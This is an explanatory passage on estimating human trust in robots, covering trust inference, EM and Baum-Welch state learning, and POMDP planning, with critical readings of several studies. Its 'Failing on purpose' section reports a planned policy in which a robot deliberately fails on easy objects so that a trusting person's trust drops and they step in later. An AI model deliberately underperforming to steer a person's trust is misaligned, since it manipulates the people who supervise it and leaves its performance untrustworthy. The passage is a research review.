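Chen and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one in which b is fixed for each object, whatever the person's trust. They scored both by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of people's choices under each rule, so closer to zero is better. The rule with trust scored −153.37 and the rule without it −156.40.

This is a small improvement, and the rule with trust has seven adjustable parameters, while the simpler rule has three. The seven are a γ and an η for each of the three kinds of object, plus one parameter for the noise in the trust ratings. By AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 points for each parameter, the simpler rule would be about 2 points better. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores of both rules to large differences between people.

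Participants' behaviour in the later experiments supports a link between trust and choices. They let the robot take bottles even when their trust was low, but let it take the glass only when their trust was higher. Some of this link may reflect stable differences between people, since a cautious person may both give low trust ratings and intervene more often.

The rule also makes the odd prediction that even someone certain the robot will succeed with a bottle will step in 27 per cent of the time. The expected score for a bottle is b, which can't exceed 1, and S(1) is 0.73. A common remedy is to multiply the expected score by a number representing how consistently people choose the better option. If that number were 10, hardly anyone in the example would step in at a bottle. The robot would then learn even less from someone staying put, but a single intervention would lower the probability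 of high trust from 0.50 to 0.05.

### Combining choices with performance and ratings

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a fuller version of this approach, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (Optimo), which Xu and Gregory Dudek first published in 2015. Optimo combines the robot's performance, the person's interventions and occasional ratings in one probabilistic network. It represents trust as a number from 0 to 1, divides that range into 300 bins, and updates the probability that trust falls in each bin every few seconds.

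The data came from 21 robotics researchers, who supervised a simulated drone as it used a camera to follow roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over at any time by pushing a stick on a gamepad. While the drone flew, they pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and after each of ten short sessions they rated their trust on a continuous scale. Xu fitted a separate version of the model to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the other five.

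In the predict step, the expected trust is

t + w₀ + w₁q + w₂(q − q₋)

where t is the previous trust, q is the robot's performance over the last few seconds (1 if it never lost the boundary it was following) and q₋ is its performance just before that. For one participant the weights were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. Three seconds of good flying raised this person's trust by 0.0064, the start of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds of failure lowered it by 0.0089.

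In the correct step, the probability that the same person intervenes is

S(131.2 − 157.1t − 9887Δt + 83.84x)

where t is now the current trust, Δt is its change since the last update, and x is 1 if the person has just been told to follow a different boundary and 0 otherwise. While trust is steady, this works almost like a switch. The probability of an intervention is over 99 per cent at a trust of 0.80 and under 1 per cent at 0.87. But a recent fall in trust of just 0.004, or a change of target, makes an intervention nearly certain even at full trust. Including x matters because a person who takes over to steer towards a new target has not necessarily lost any trust. In practice the link was looser than these weights suggest, since the model predicted this person's interventions correctly only 72 per cent of the time in the later sessions.

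The model's typical error in predicting trust ratings across all participants was 0.12 when it updated once per session and 0.16 when it updated every three seconds. Lee and Moray's older time-series model had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person using only the robot's record of its failures. Its error was 0.14 when Xu fitted it to everyone at once and added an outside measure of performance.

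Optimo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only 7 of the 21 participants. This is partly because each person gave only five test ratings, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. But a running total of the button presses correlated significantly for 8 participants. Optimo also used the button presses in the test sessions, so its accuracy does not show how much a robot could learn from interventions alone. Xu found better evidence on that question in a separate analysis, where people's ratings were strongly related to how much of a session they had spent intervening, and only weakly to how often the robot had failed.

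### Reliance is not trust

People also leave work to a robot for reasons other than trust. They may be busy, have given up trying to correct it, or trust themselves even less than the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, measured the effect of being busy. Eleven students had to supervise a simulated robot collecting items from grocery shelves while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. They interrupted the robot in 9.5 per cent of cases, compared with 17.3 per cent in an earlier study without the cursor task.

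For items behind an obstacle, the researchers estimated the probability that a person lets the robot continue as S(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7). T is trust, self-reported on an 11-point scale, and G is engagement with the ball, scored from 0 to 10 by how well the person tracked it in the previous round. One point of engagement has the same effect as two points of trust. Someone with a trust of 3 who tracks the ball closely (G = 9) lets the robot continue 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for someone with a trust of 8 who hardly follows it (G = 4). The estimates come from few people, and engagement as low as 4 was probably uncommon, since tracking scores averaged over 80 per cent. For items with a clear path, the probability was at least 97 per cent regardless of trust or engagement.

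A robot that knows how busy the person is can allow for this. Suppose it starts with even odds that the person's trust is 3 or 8. If a person with an engagement of 9 lets it fetch an item from behind an obstacle, the probability that trust is 8 rises only to 0.53, about as little as when someone at the table lets the arm take a bottle. However, Mangalindan and Srivastava point out that poor tracking may be a sign of distrust, because people look away from the ball to watch a robot they distrust.

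In a second experiment, the robot estimated trust and engagement without any ratings, using a particle filter. This is a version of the Bayes filter for states that can take any value on a scale. The robot keeps many guesses about the person's trust and engagement, updates each one using the transition model with some random variation, and gives more weight to the guesses that make the person's latest choice more likely.

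Counting how often a person goes along with a robot can be even more misleading. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, studied 73 students at a US military school who searched buildings in a simulation. A robot scouted each building and reported it as safe or dangerous, and the student then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on took 20 seconds and so did taking it off, while entering a dangerous building without it cost three minutes. The robot was wrong about 3 of the 15 buildings in each mission. These were the most common patterns in the second mission:

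| What the person did | Times they followed the robot, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Followed every recommendation | 15 |
| Never wore the gear | 14 |
| Followed the robot when it was at least 80% confident | 12 |
| Followed the robot when it was at least 90% confident | 11 |

The robot reported 14 of the buildings as safe, so people who never wore the gear agreed with it 14 times, whether or not they listened to it. The people who made the best use of its reports followed it only 12 times and never entered a dangerous building unprotected. Three students wore no gear in any mission. Pynadath and colleagues attribute this more to motivation than to trust, because dying in the game bothered these students less than the real wait for the gear.

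Following every recommendation did not necessarily mean complete trust either. The robot stated how confident it was in half of the missions. Of the 170 cases in which someone's behaviour came closest to following every recommendation, 160 were in the other half. Many of these people probably knew that the robot made mistakes but had no way to tell when.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* questions whether people can trust a robot at all. It draws on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that we remain the judge of what someone does when we rely on them, but give up that position when we trust them. By this standard, the decision rule for the table describes only reliance, because the person judges the robot's chances again with each object. Lee and See's definition of trust, however, does not require people to give up their judgement.

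### States that behaviour cannot tell apart

A person's choice should change the robot's odds between two states only if that choice is more likely in one state than in the other. If each choice is as likely in one state as in the other, the robot cannot learn from the person's choices which state is true, however long it watches.

At the table, suppose one person thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with the glass and minds a broken glass only as much as the score implies. Another thinks it has a 90 per cent chance but minds a broken glass five times as much, perhaps because it is their own. Under the decision rule, both let the robot take the glass 14 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes everyone values the glass equally will conclude that the second person has little trust in it. If both people care about the can only as much as the score implies, the robot could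 distinguish them by their choices about it. The first would let the robot take the can 40 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent.

In Xu's study, every participant flew the same routes twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly between the first and second time, but the amount they intervened and their button presses did not. A robot that relied on behaviour alone would probably have missed the change in trust.

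Pynadath and colleagues tested which beliefs a robot can recover from behaviour. After each mission, the students answered 43 questions about the robot, the task and themselves. To predict one student's answers, the researchers found the other students whose decisions to follow or ignore the robot were most similar, and used the spread of their answers as the prediction. They then counted how often this gave the student's real answer a higher probability than a prediction based on everyone else's answers did:

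| Statement or question | Students predicted better, using all behaviour patterns | Using only common patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is capable of its tasks | 84% | 75% |
| I feel confident about the robot's capability | 85% | 74% |
| I understand how the robot's camera senses things | 67% | 50% |
| How rushed was the task? | 65% | 47% |
| How far do you trust your own decisions without the robot? | 65% | 42% |

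A pattern counted as common if at least five students showed it in a mission. Using only the common patterns did not help predict whether students understood the camera, and it made predictions worse for most students on the last two questions. The percentages measure how often behaviour improved a prediction, not how accurate the prediction was.

The number of decisions used also mattered. With only the common patterns, the first five decisions improved predictions about the robot's capability for 66 per cent of students, and the first ten did so for 78 per cent. For predictions of how successful the students felt they had been, the first five decisions did not help (49 per cent), but the first ten did (68 per cent). Most of the robot's mistakes came after the fifth building, so students had less reason to behave differently before then.

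The beliefs that are hard to recover are important. A student who follows the robot because they doubt their own judgement needs different help from a student who understands the robot's sensors and agrees with it. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to get some of this information from the person.

### When to ask

A question is worth the interruption if the answer could change what the robot does next, and if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose that the robot from the two-level example never drops anything and is about to move the wine glass. If it reaches straight for the glass, it earns about 2.6 points on average with a person whose trust is high (3 × 0.86) and 0.4 with a person whose trust is low (3 × 0.14). It could instead lift something harmless first. Suppose that this costs 0.6 points' worth of time but always wins over a doubtful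 person, so that it yields 2.0 points in either case. The value of asking then depends on the robot's belief:

| P(high trust) | Better action without asking | Points gained from a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lift something harmless first | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | Lift something harmless first | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | Lift something harmless first | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | Reach for the glass | 0.08 |

If an interruption is as bad as losing 0.2 points, the robot should ask when its estimated probability of trust is 0.50 or 0.70, but not when it is 0.10 or 0.95. The answer is most useful when the two actions look about equally good. In this example, that happens at a probability of about 0.73, even though the robot is least certain about the person's trust at 0.50.

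Real answers are less reliable. If the answer were right only four times in five, the gain at 0.70 would fall from 0.42 to 0.24 points. Some of Xu's participants accidentally pressed the wrong button when the gamepad prompted them, and people found it hard to rate their trust in a robot they had not worked with. A robot will therefore learn little by asking a newcomer for a rating before work begins. A better time to ask is after the person has seen it do something difficult.

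When people are absorbed in another task, they let the robot carry on simply because they are busy, so their choices reveal the least about their satisfaction. They are often also the people who mind interruptions most. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* adds that asking people directly about trust can make them feel pressured.

One way to reduce the burden is to have people report only changes. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a group of simulated robots searching for survivors. They could report at any time that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the simulation paused for a report only if 45 seconds had passed since the last one. Without such a limit, a long gap between reports could mean either that trust was steady or that the person was too busy to report.

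Williams and colleagues also sorted people into three groups according to how their trust responded to the robots' performance. Using a separate model for each group, rather than one model for everybody, reduced the largest errors. A robot that could quickly tell which group a new person belonged to might need few reports afterwards. But the researchers grouped people using data from a whole session, and did not test how many reports a robot would need to identify a new person's group.

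Asking a specific question can also help establish why a person made a choice. If someone takes the wine glass out of the robot's path, asking whether they expected the robot to drop it or wanted to carry it themselves separates low trust from a preference that successful lifts would not change. Asking them to rate their trust from 1 to 7 is less informative because the rating, like the choice, could have several causes.

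## Learning the model from data

The Bayes filter needs complete transition and observation models. Even a small model contains dozens of probabilities, such as the chance that a doubtful person becomes trusting after a success. Researchers estimate these probabilities in two ways from records of people working with robots.

One way to learn the model is to ask people about their state repeatedly during the work and fit the model to their answers, as Chen and colleagues did when they collected a trust rating after each object. Researchers also need such answers to train models that predict a person's state from gaze or pulse. The answers are noisy, but the question specifies what the hidden variable is supposed to be. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) offers such data for automated driving. In a simulated self-driving car, 31 people rated their trust at particular events and reported their comfort continuously,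 so a model can learn how each changes over a ride.

The other way to learn the model is to record only what the robot did and how people responded, then use an algorithm to search for hidden states that would explain the responses. Nobody has to interrupt the work, so logs from ordinary use are enough. But the states have no labels, so researchers have to decide afterwards what they mean.

### Expectation-maximization with two states

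The standard algorithm for discovering hidden states is expectation-maximization, or EM. Researchers know neither the person's state at each moment nor the model's probabilities, so EM starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. It infers the states from the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then estimates the probabilities from the inferred states by counting.

*What is the expectation maximization algorithm?*, by Do and Batzoglou, explains the algorithm with two biased coins. In each of five rounds, someone picks a coin at random and tosses it ten times. The task is to estimate both biases without knowing which coin was used in each round. The same calculation works for a person who is either trusting or doubtful throughout each session. Suppose the two states are equally likely beforehand, and a robot reaches for ten glasses in each of five sessions. The person lets it carry on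 9, 4, 8, 3 and 7 times.

1. Guess the probabilities. For example, a trusting person lets the robot carry on 70 per cent of the time, and a doubtful person 40 per cent.
2. Guess the states. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person was trusting in each session. For the last session, with 7 out of 10, it is 0.86.
3. Re-estimate the probabilities by dividing each session between the two states. The last session counts as 8.6 choices by a trusting person and 1.4 by a doubtful one. Over all five sessions, the trusting state receives 29.7 choices, and in 23.2 of them the robot carried on, which makes 78 per cent. The doubtful state gets 7.8 out of 20.3, or 38 per cent.
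4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

| Times the robot carried on, out of 10 | P(trusting), first pass | P(trusting), at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The estimates settle at 80 and 38 per cent. No pass makes the recorded choices less probable, but EM can stop improving before it reaches the best estimates. If both guesses had started at 50 per cent, step 2 would have split every session evenly, and both estimates would have moved to 62 per cent and stayed there. Researchers therefore run EM from many random starting points and keep the best result. Swapping the two starting guesses would have produced the same percentages with the states swapped, because EM only finds two groups of sessions and the researcher chooses which one to call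 "trusting".

When the state can change from one choice to the next, researchers use a version of EM called the Baum-Welch algorithm. Step 2 then takes more work, because what a person did before and after a given moment is also evidence about their state at that moment. A forward pass runs the Bayes filter through the record, and a backward pass adds the later evidence. Someone who steps in once, between two occasions when they let the robot take the glass, may well have trusted it all along. A robot in the middle of a task cannot use evidence from the future, but an algorithm working on a finished record can. Step 3 now also re-estimates the transition model:

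P(p′ | p, a) = (expected moves from p to p′ after action a) / (expected times in p when the robot took action a)

If the record suggests that people were doubtful 40 of the times the robot lifted a can, and became trusting after 10 of them, the new estimate for the probability of that change is 0.25.

### A trust state learned from agreement

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) used Baum-Welch to learn a model of trust without asking participants about trust. Online participants searched 45 simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time. For each building they chose heavy armour, which always took 7 seconds, or light armour, which took 3 seconds but added another 20 if there were gunmen inside. The training data recorded whether 196 participants agreed with each recommendation.

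The algorithm found one state in which people agreed with the robot 97.87 per cent of the time and another in which they disagreed 99.71 per cent of the time. Akash and colleagues call these high and low trust. With probabilities this extreme, the state is nearly equivalent to whether the person agreed this time, so it is hardly hidden.

People can also agree for reasons unrelated to trust. When the robot reports a building as safe, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23) and heavy armour takes 7. Someone who knows only the robot's report would do best to wear heavy armour every time. That person would accept every warning and reject every all-clear, which would appear in the model as trust that rises and falls from one building to the next. The learned probabilities are consistent with this explanation. When the robot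 recommended heavy armour, the probability that people would next be in the high-trust state was over 91 per cent, even if the robot's previous recommendation had been wrong. Akash and colleagues attribute this to caution, and they note that participants did not know how often the robot failed.

In the learned model, changes in trust depended on how much the robot explained. In most situations, people were most likely to leave the high-trust state when the robot also showed them thermal images from inside the building. The images let them spot the robot's mistakes, so leaving that state was often a good thing.

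### Willingness to help as the hidden state

Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, learned a model in this way and then tested with new participants whether a robot could use it to plan. Their hidden state is prosociality, a person's willingness to help others, rather than satisfaction, but learning a model of satisfaction from behaviour would involve the same steps and difficulties.

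The data came from 540 people who played an online game alongside a robot. Each player collected their own tokens in a grid with four rooms. Twenty seconds into each of the five rounds, either the person or the robot became trapped in a room. Only the other player could free them, by walking in, which took time away from collecting tokens. Participants were not told whether the game was cooperative or competitive, and all earned the same three dollars. Each person had three chances to free the robot, and the robot had two to free the person. The robot always helped some participants and never helped others. For some, the room flashed to draw attention to the trapped robot.

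When a robot helped, people's odds of helping it rose by a factor of 10.42 (95 per cent confidence interval 5.09 to 21.32). For someone with a 20 per cent chance of helping, that would raise the chance to about 72 per cent. Flashing raised the odds by an estimated factor of 1.74, but the interval of 0.94 to 3.22 includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

Zahedi and colleagues then applied Baum-Welch to the records. In their model, the robot chooses whether to help when the person is trapped and whether to signal when it is trapped itself. The only observation is whether the person frees the robot. When the person is trapped, the robot observes nothing about their willingness to help, and its belief changes only through the transition model. The researchers tried models with two to five hidden states, with 30 random starts each, and chose the four-state model because it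 had the highest log-likelihood (−560.23). They named the states non-prosocial, low-prosocial, mid-prosocial and high-prosocial.

A four-state model of this form has 59 free probabilities to learn from only 1,620 yes-or-no responses, three from each participant. Of these probabilities, 48 are for transitions, 8 for responses and 3 for the starting state. Each participant's robot also treated them the same way throughout, so nobody saw a robot help once and refuse the next time. Any prediction about a robot that mixes the two therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

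### The policy test

For the second study, another 100 people, divided equally among five policies, played a nine-round version of the game. The learned policy used the robot's belief to weigh the loss from helping and signalling against later gains in prosociality. The myopic policy used the same model and belief but looked only one step ahead. The reactive policy, which used no belief, helped if the person had helped last time and signalled if they had not. Of the other two policies, one always helped and signalled, and the other never did either.

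| Policy | Team's tokens per round, compared with the learned policy | Rate at which people helped, compared with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always help and signal | +0.027 (p = 1.0) | −8 points (p = 0.29) |
| Never help or signal | −12.96 (p < 0.001) | −17 points (p < 0.001) |
| Reactive | −5.19 (p = 0.01) | −4 points (p = 0.84) |
| Myopic | −6.13 (p = 0.001) | −18 points (p < 0.001) |

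Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. The learned policy clearly earned more tokens than three of the others, but it only matched a robot that always helped and signalled. Zahedi and colleagues say people helped more often with the learned policy than with any other, but their tests do not support this for the always-help and reactive policies. With about 20 people per policy, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

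The belief model therefore achieved no higher a token score than a robot could by always helping. The first study had already pointed to that rule, since being helped made people much more likely to help, and a robot can follow it without inferring a hidden state. The gain over the myopic policy does show that planning ahead was worthwhile for a robot that had to count the cost of its actions. Zahedi and colleagues also report that the learned policy took fewer costly actions than always helping did. That would matter for a robot whose time is expensive, but the token score leaves out the cost they assigned to those actions, and they do not report how many the policy avoided. A belief would be more useful in a task where the same action helps with one person and backfires with another.

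### Choosing the number of states

Choosing the model with the highest log-likelihood normally favours more states. A five-state model can reproduce any four-state model by duplicating one state, so its best fit to the same data is at least as good. If four states scored higher than five, either the 30 starts missed the best five-state solution or the scores came from data outside the training set. The result is not good evidence in either case that people have four levels of prosociality.

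The usual remedy is to penalize complexity. Going from two states to four adds 46 probabilities to this model, so by AIC the log-likelihood would have to improve by more than 46 to justify the change. Zahedi and colleagues report the log-likelihood only for four states, so readers cannot make the comparison. BIC, a similar score, is usually stricter because its penalty grows with the amount of data.

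Penalties do not solve the problem when the model is wrong in some other way, as Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) showed in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*. They simulated animals that switched between two states, added a complication that the fitted models ignored, and checked how often each score chose two states. Each row below summarises 100 data sets of 5,000 observations:

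| What the fitted models ignored | AIC correct | BIC correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 100% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 0% | 30% |
| Differences between individuals | 3% | 79% |
| An influence of the state before last | 0% | 2% |

The extra states accounted for whatever the model had left out. People who work with robots also differ from one another, and the tangram study suggested that they react to more than their latest state. If some players of the token game almost always help and others almost never do, EM can represent these two kinds of people as two states that a person rarely leaves. Three responses per person are too few to distinguish a lasting trait from a temporary state.

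A third score, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), also rewards clearly distinct states. It did better in most of these simulations, but it does badly when two real states lead to similar behaviour, as trust and mere politeness might. *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024) also found that AIC and BIC chose too many states, but *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) found that they tended to choose too few when the true number was eight.

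Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formula will work everywhere, and recommend combining the scores with expert knowledge, checks on the model's fit and the purpose of the study. The purpose matters because a robot that only forecasts whether someone will help may work well enough with one state too many, but if it tries to move people into a particular state, it matters whether that state exists.

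Another approach is to infer the number of states from the data while learning the model. Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) did this for a driving simulator in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, using a method that sets no upper limit on the number of states. They tracked markers on the driver's hands and the steering wheel, and the states the method found are patterns of movement. Anyone can check such a state by looking at what the driver was doing at the time, which isn't possible for a level of willingness or satisfaction.

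### What the learned states mean

After training the model, Zahedi and colleagues named its four states based on how stable they were and how people moved between them. The robot's reward depends on the order of these names. With the settings in the policy test, the states gave rewards of about 0, 3, 14 and 41 points per event, and helping or signalling reduced the reward by 15. If a researcher misinterpreted the top state, the robot would work toward the wrong goal.

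There is some reason to worry about this. Part of the data came from an earlier experiment by Hu, Akash and colleagues (2024), in *Prosocial Acts Towards AI Shaped By Reciprocation And Awareness*, who asked people afterwards why they had or had not helped. These were the most common reasons for not helping:

| Reason | Without flashing | With flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice that the robot was trapped | 35% | 10% |
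| Saw the game as a competition | 24% | 32% |
| Put their own tokens first | 22% | 15% |
| Did not know how to help | 9% | 22% |
| Did not care | 10% | 17% |

Flashing raised the share of opportunities in which people helped from 45 to 54 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to attention. Someone who never noticed the robot looks the same in the data as someone who noticed and did not care, although only the second person is unwilling. The learned model can partly account for this because the probability of help depends on the signal as well as the state. But it will still tend to place a person who keeps overlooking the robot in the "non-prosocial" state.

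The policy test also tracked the robot's belief, which moved towards the high-prosocial state faster under the learned policy than under constant helping. This does not measure any change in the people, because the belief is an output of the model. It rises whenever the transition model predicts that the robot's action will make someone more willing, even in rounds where the person has no chance to respond. If the model overestimated the effect of helping, the belief would rise too far, and this error would make the results look better. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred people's motives from behaviour and did not verify them.

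Verifying what a learned state represents would require evidence that wasn't used in the learning. Researchers could ask players between rounds how willing they were to help, keep the answers out of the training data, and see whether the robot's belief about each player's state predicts those answers. They could also test whether people in the "high-prosocial" state are more likely to help a third player. For a learned state called "satisfied", a natural test is whether it predicts who chooses to work with the robot again.

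### New people and different people

Akash and colleagues assumed that one set of probabilities describes everyone. The opposite approach, a separate model for each person, needs far more data than most people will ever provide, since nobody can estimate 59 probabilities from three responses. A compromise is to start with the population's average and move towards the individual as evidence comes in, much as Guo and Yang did with trust ratings. In its simplest form, the average counts as a number of imaginary observations:

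estimate = (m·r + k) / (m + n)

Here r is the population's rate, m is the weight given to that rate, and k is the number of times this person has done something in n opportunities. Suppose people in general let the robot take the glass half the time, and m is 10. If a newcomer allows it four times out of four, the estimate rises to 0.64. After 40 times out of 40, it reaches 0.90. A larger m makes sense when people are more alike.

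Before the first interaction, the robot has no evidence from the person's behaviour. Besides a general disposition to trust, a newcomer may bring some of what *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) calls learned trust, which comes from what they have heard or from similar machines. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,457 young adults to find out which personal factors are associated with trust in automated vehicles. The most important predictors included perceived risks and benefits, trust in institutions, experience, and beliefs about how the vehicle worked. A vehicle could ask each new passenger a few questions on these subjects and use the answers to set its starting belief about that passenger's trust. However, a survey can show only what people say about their trust, and the vehicle might soon correct its belief over the first few rides.

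### Models closer to satisfaction

*Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (Zahedi, Mehrotra, Misu and Akash, IJCAI 2025) presents a computational model of well-being and trust in automated vehicles. Well-being is closer to satisfaction than willingness to help is, because it covers more of what a passenger cares about. It still differs from satisfaction with the vehicle, because a passenger can feel bad about missing a meeting but have no complaint about the driving. A model that learns from passengers' reports has to separate the two, and researchers could make this possible by, for example, asking passengers about both.

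Zheng and colleagues describe an older POMDP, used in a robotic wheelchair and a walking aid, that predicted what the user wanted to do and received feedback in terms of "satisfaction". This feedback avoids part of the problem because it ties the hidden state to something the user has expressed, so nobody has to name the state afterwards.

A robot could also learn to predict just which action the person expects next. People can say precisely what they expect, and their answers are easy to compare with what the robot then does. Xie and colleagues collected such answers when they had players guess where the drone would go. A robot that learned to predict these guesses could estimate how surprising each of its options would be before choosing one. It would still need other evidence of satisfaction, since a person may expect the robot to drop the glass and still be unhappy when it does.

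## Choosing actions when the person's state is uncertain

A robot with a model of the person and an up-to-date belief still needs a policy, which gives an action for every belief it might hold. To find a good policy, a planner works out how many points the robot can expect from each belief if it acts well from then on.

### The value of a belief

This expected total is called the value of the belief, and it satisfies the equation

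V(bel, e) = max_a [ r(bel, e, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | bel, e, a) · V(bel′, e′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward the robot expects from action a, averaged over the person's possible states. For each observation o the robot might make next, the sum includes the probability of o multiplied by the value of continuing from the updated belief bel′ and the new task state e′. γ is the discount factor, and max_a means the robot takes the action with the highest total.

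Suppose that only a bottle and the wine glass are left on the table, and that the robot never drops anything. As in the earlier example with two levels of trust, a person with low trust lets the robot take the bottle 65 per cent of the time and the glass 14 per cent. With high trust, the figures are 71 and 86 per cent. Each success turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.2. Without discounting, the two possible orders have these values:

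| P(high trust) at the start | Bottle first | Glass first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.29 |

When high and low trust are equally likely, the robot expects 1.50 points from reaching for the glass now and 0.68 from reaching for the bottle, so if it looked only one step ahead, it would start with the glass. Looking two steps ahead, it would start with the bottle, because lifting the bottle first raises the average probability of high trust from 0.50 to 0.56, which makes reaching for the glass afterwards worth 1.64 points.

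An action can advance the task, change the person's state and reveal that state, and the equation accounts for all three. Progress on the task enters through r and e′. Changes in the person's state enter through bel′ because the transition model helps determine the new belief, and information enters through bel′ because different observations lead to different beliefs. Information is useful only if the robot would act differently depending on what it observes. With two objects left, the robot can't do so, because only one object will remain after the first, whatever the person does.

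### Approximate solvers

With more objects, a complete plan has to name the next object for every possible series of responses. For five different objects and two possible responses (staying put or stepping in), there are 1,658,880 such plans. If the robot can also fail, there are three possible outcomes at each step and about 845 trillion plans.

A planner can avoid listing every plan by working backwards from the last object and keeping only the plans that are best for at least one belief. In the two-level example, the value of each plan changes along a straight line as the probability of high trust increases, so the planner keeps only the plans whose lines are highest at some probability. In longer tasks, however, even the remaining plans become too many to handle.

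Most of the robots described below therefore use approximate solvers. A common one is SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008. It starts from the robot's initial belief and simulates actions and responses to find the beliefs that the robot could reach by acting well. It then improves the policy only at those beliefs. It keeps a lower bound on the value of the initial belief, which its current policy can achieve, and an upper bound, which no policy can exceed. It stops when the two bounds are close enough.

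All this happens before the work begins. During the work, the robot only looks up the action for its current belief, observes the person's response and updates the belief.

### Bottles first, glass last

Chen and colleagues used SARSOP to compute a policy for the table-clearing task and tested it against a robot whose model left out trust and made the chance of an intervention depend only on the object. Under that model, the order of removal changes the expected reward only through discounting, so the comparison robot took the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot took the three bottles first and the glass last.

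Some participants watched videos of the arm online and others sat at a table with the real arm. Each person worked with only one of the two robots, and both robots always succeeded. The trust-aware robot did not use participants' trust ratings.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-aware robot | 101 | 10 |
| People with the comparison robot | 100 | 10 |
| Drop in interventions at the can | 54% | 100% |
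| Drop in interventions at the glass | 31% | 71% |
| p-value for the higher total score | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The drops are relative to the comparison robot, so with ten people in each group, a drop of 71 per cent must mean that seven people stopped the comparison robot at the glass and two stopped the trust-aware one. An exact test gives about a 7 per cent probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone, so the laboratory result for the glass is weak evidence on its own. The difference in total score is clearer, and the same pattern appeared in the online experiment, which had far more people.

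The experiments show that the order matters, but they don't show that the robot needed a belief about each person. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot with a fixed rule to take the safest objects first, which would have worked in much the same order without estimating anyone's trust. A belief is more useful when the best order differs from person to person.

### Fewer interventions at the same average trust

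People stopped the trust-aware robot less often, although it did not make them trust it significantly more on average. This is partly because of when it reached for the glass. Suppose that average trust rises from 4.0 to 5.5 over the five objects with either robot, and that people stop the arm at the glass 60 per cent of the time when trust is 4.0 and 40 per cent when it is 5.5. The comparison robot reaches for the glass first, so people stop it 60 per cent of the time. The trust-aware robot reaches for it last, so people stop it a third less often, even though trust rises by the same amount with both robots.

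Trust still did not end up higher with the robot that people interrupted less. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger effect of early successes. The comparison robot lost the chance to impress people who stopped it at the glass but strongly impressed those who let it continue, and these effects may have cancelled out in the average. The laboratory groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference in trust.

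### Failing on purpose

When the robot is good at everything, more trust always improves the score. Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting this robot try is worth −7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the team does much better if the person steps in.

In the simplest version, the policy starts with the glass, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to stop it then. Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail intentionally with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new policy starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to lower it further. If the person doesn't, the robot infers that trust is high, fails with the bottles on purpose to lower it, and reaches for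 the glass last, when the person will probably take it away.

With the smaller reward for bottles, the robot gives up at most 0.9 points by failing with all three, and each attempt at the glass that the person prevents saves 7.8 points. Three failures are therefore worthwhile if they raise the chance that the person intervenes at the glass by more than about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, they would have to raise it by about 38 percentage points.

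For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximizes trust instead of reward. It starts with the glass because the person is most likely to step in at that point, and so never see the robot fail, and because dropping the glass reduces trust less while trust is still low. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the reward-maximizing robot averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximizing robot −1.65. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between runs. Judging by the reported test statistic, the standard deviation across runs was nearly 5 points.

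No participants were exposed to this policy. The transition model was based on people who had watched the arm succeed and fail, but the model generated every intervention in the comparison. The model assumes that someone who sees the robot drop sealed bottles will trust it less with a wine glass, and that three failures in a row have the same effect as three separate ones. Real people might do something the model does not allow for, such as refusing to let the robot touch anything.

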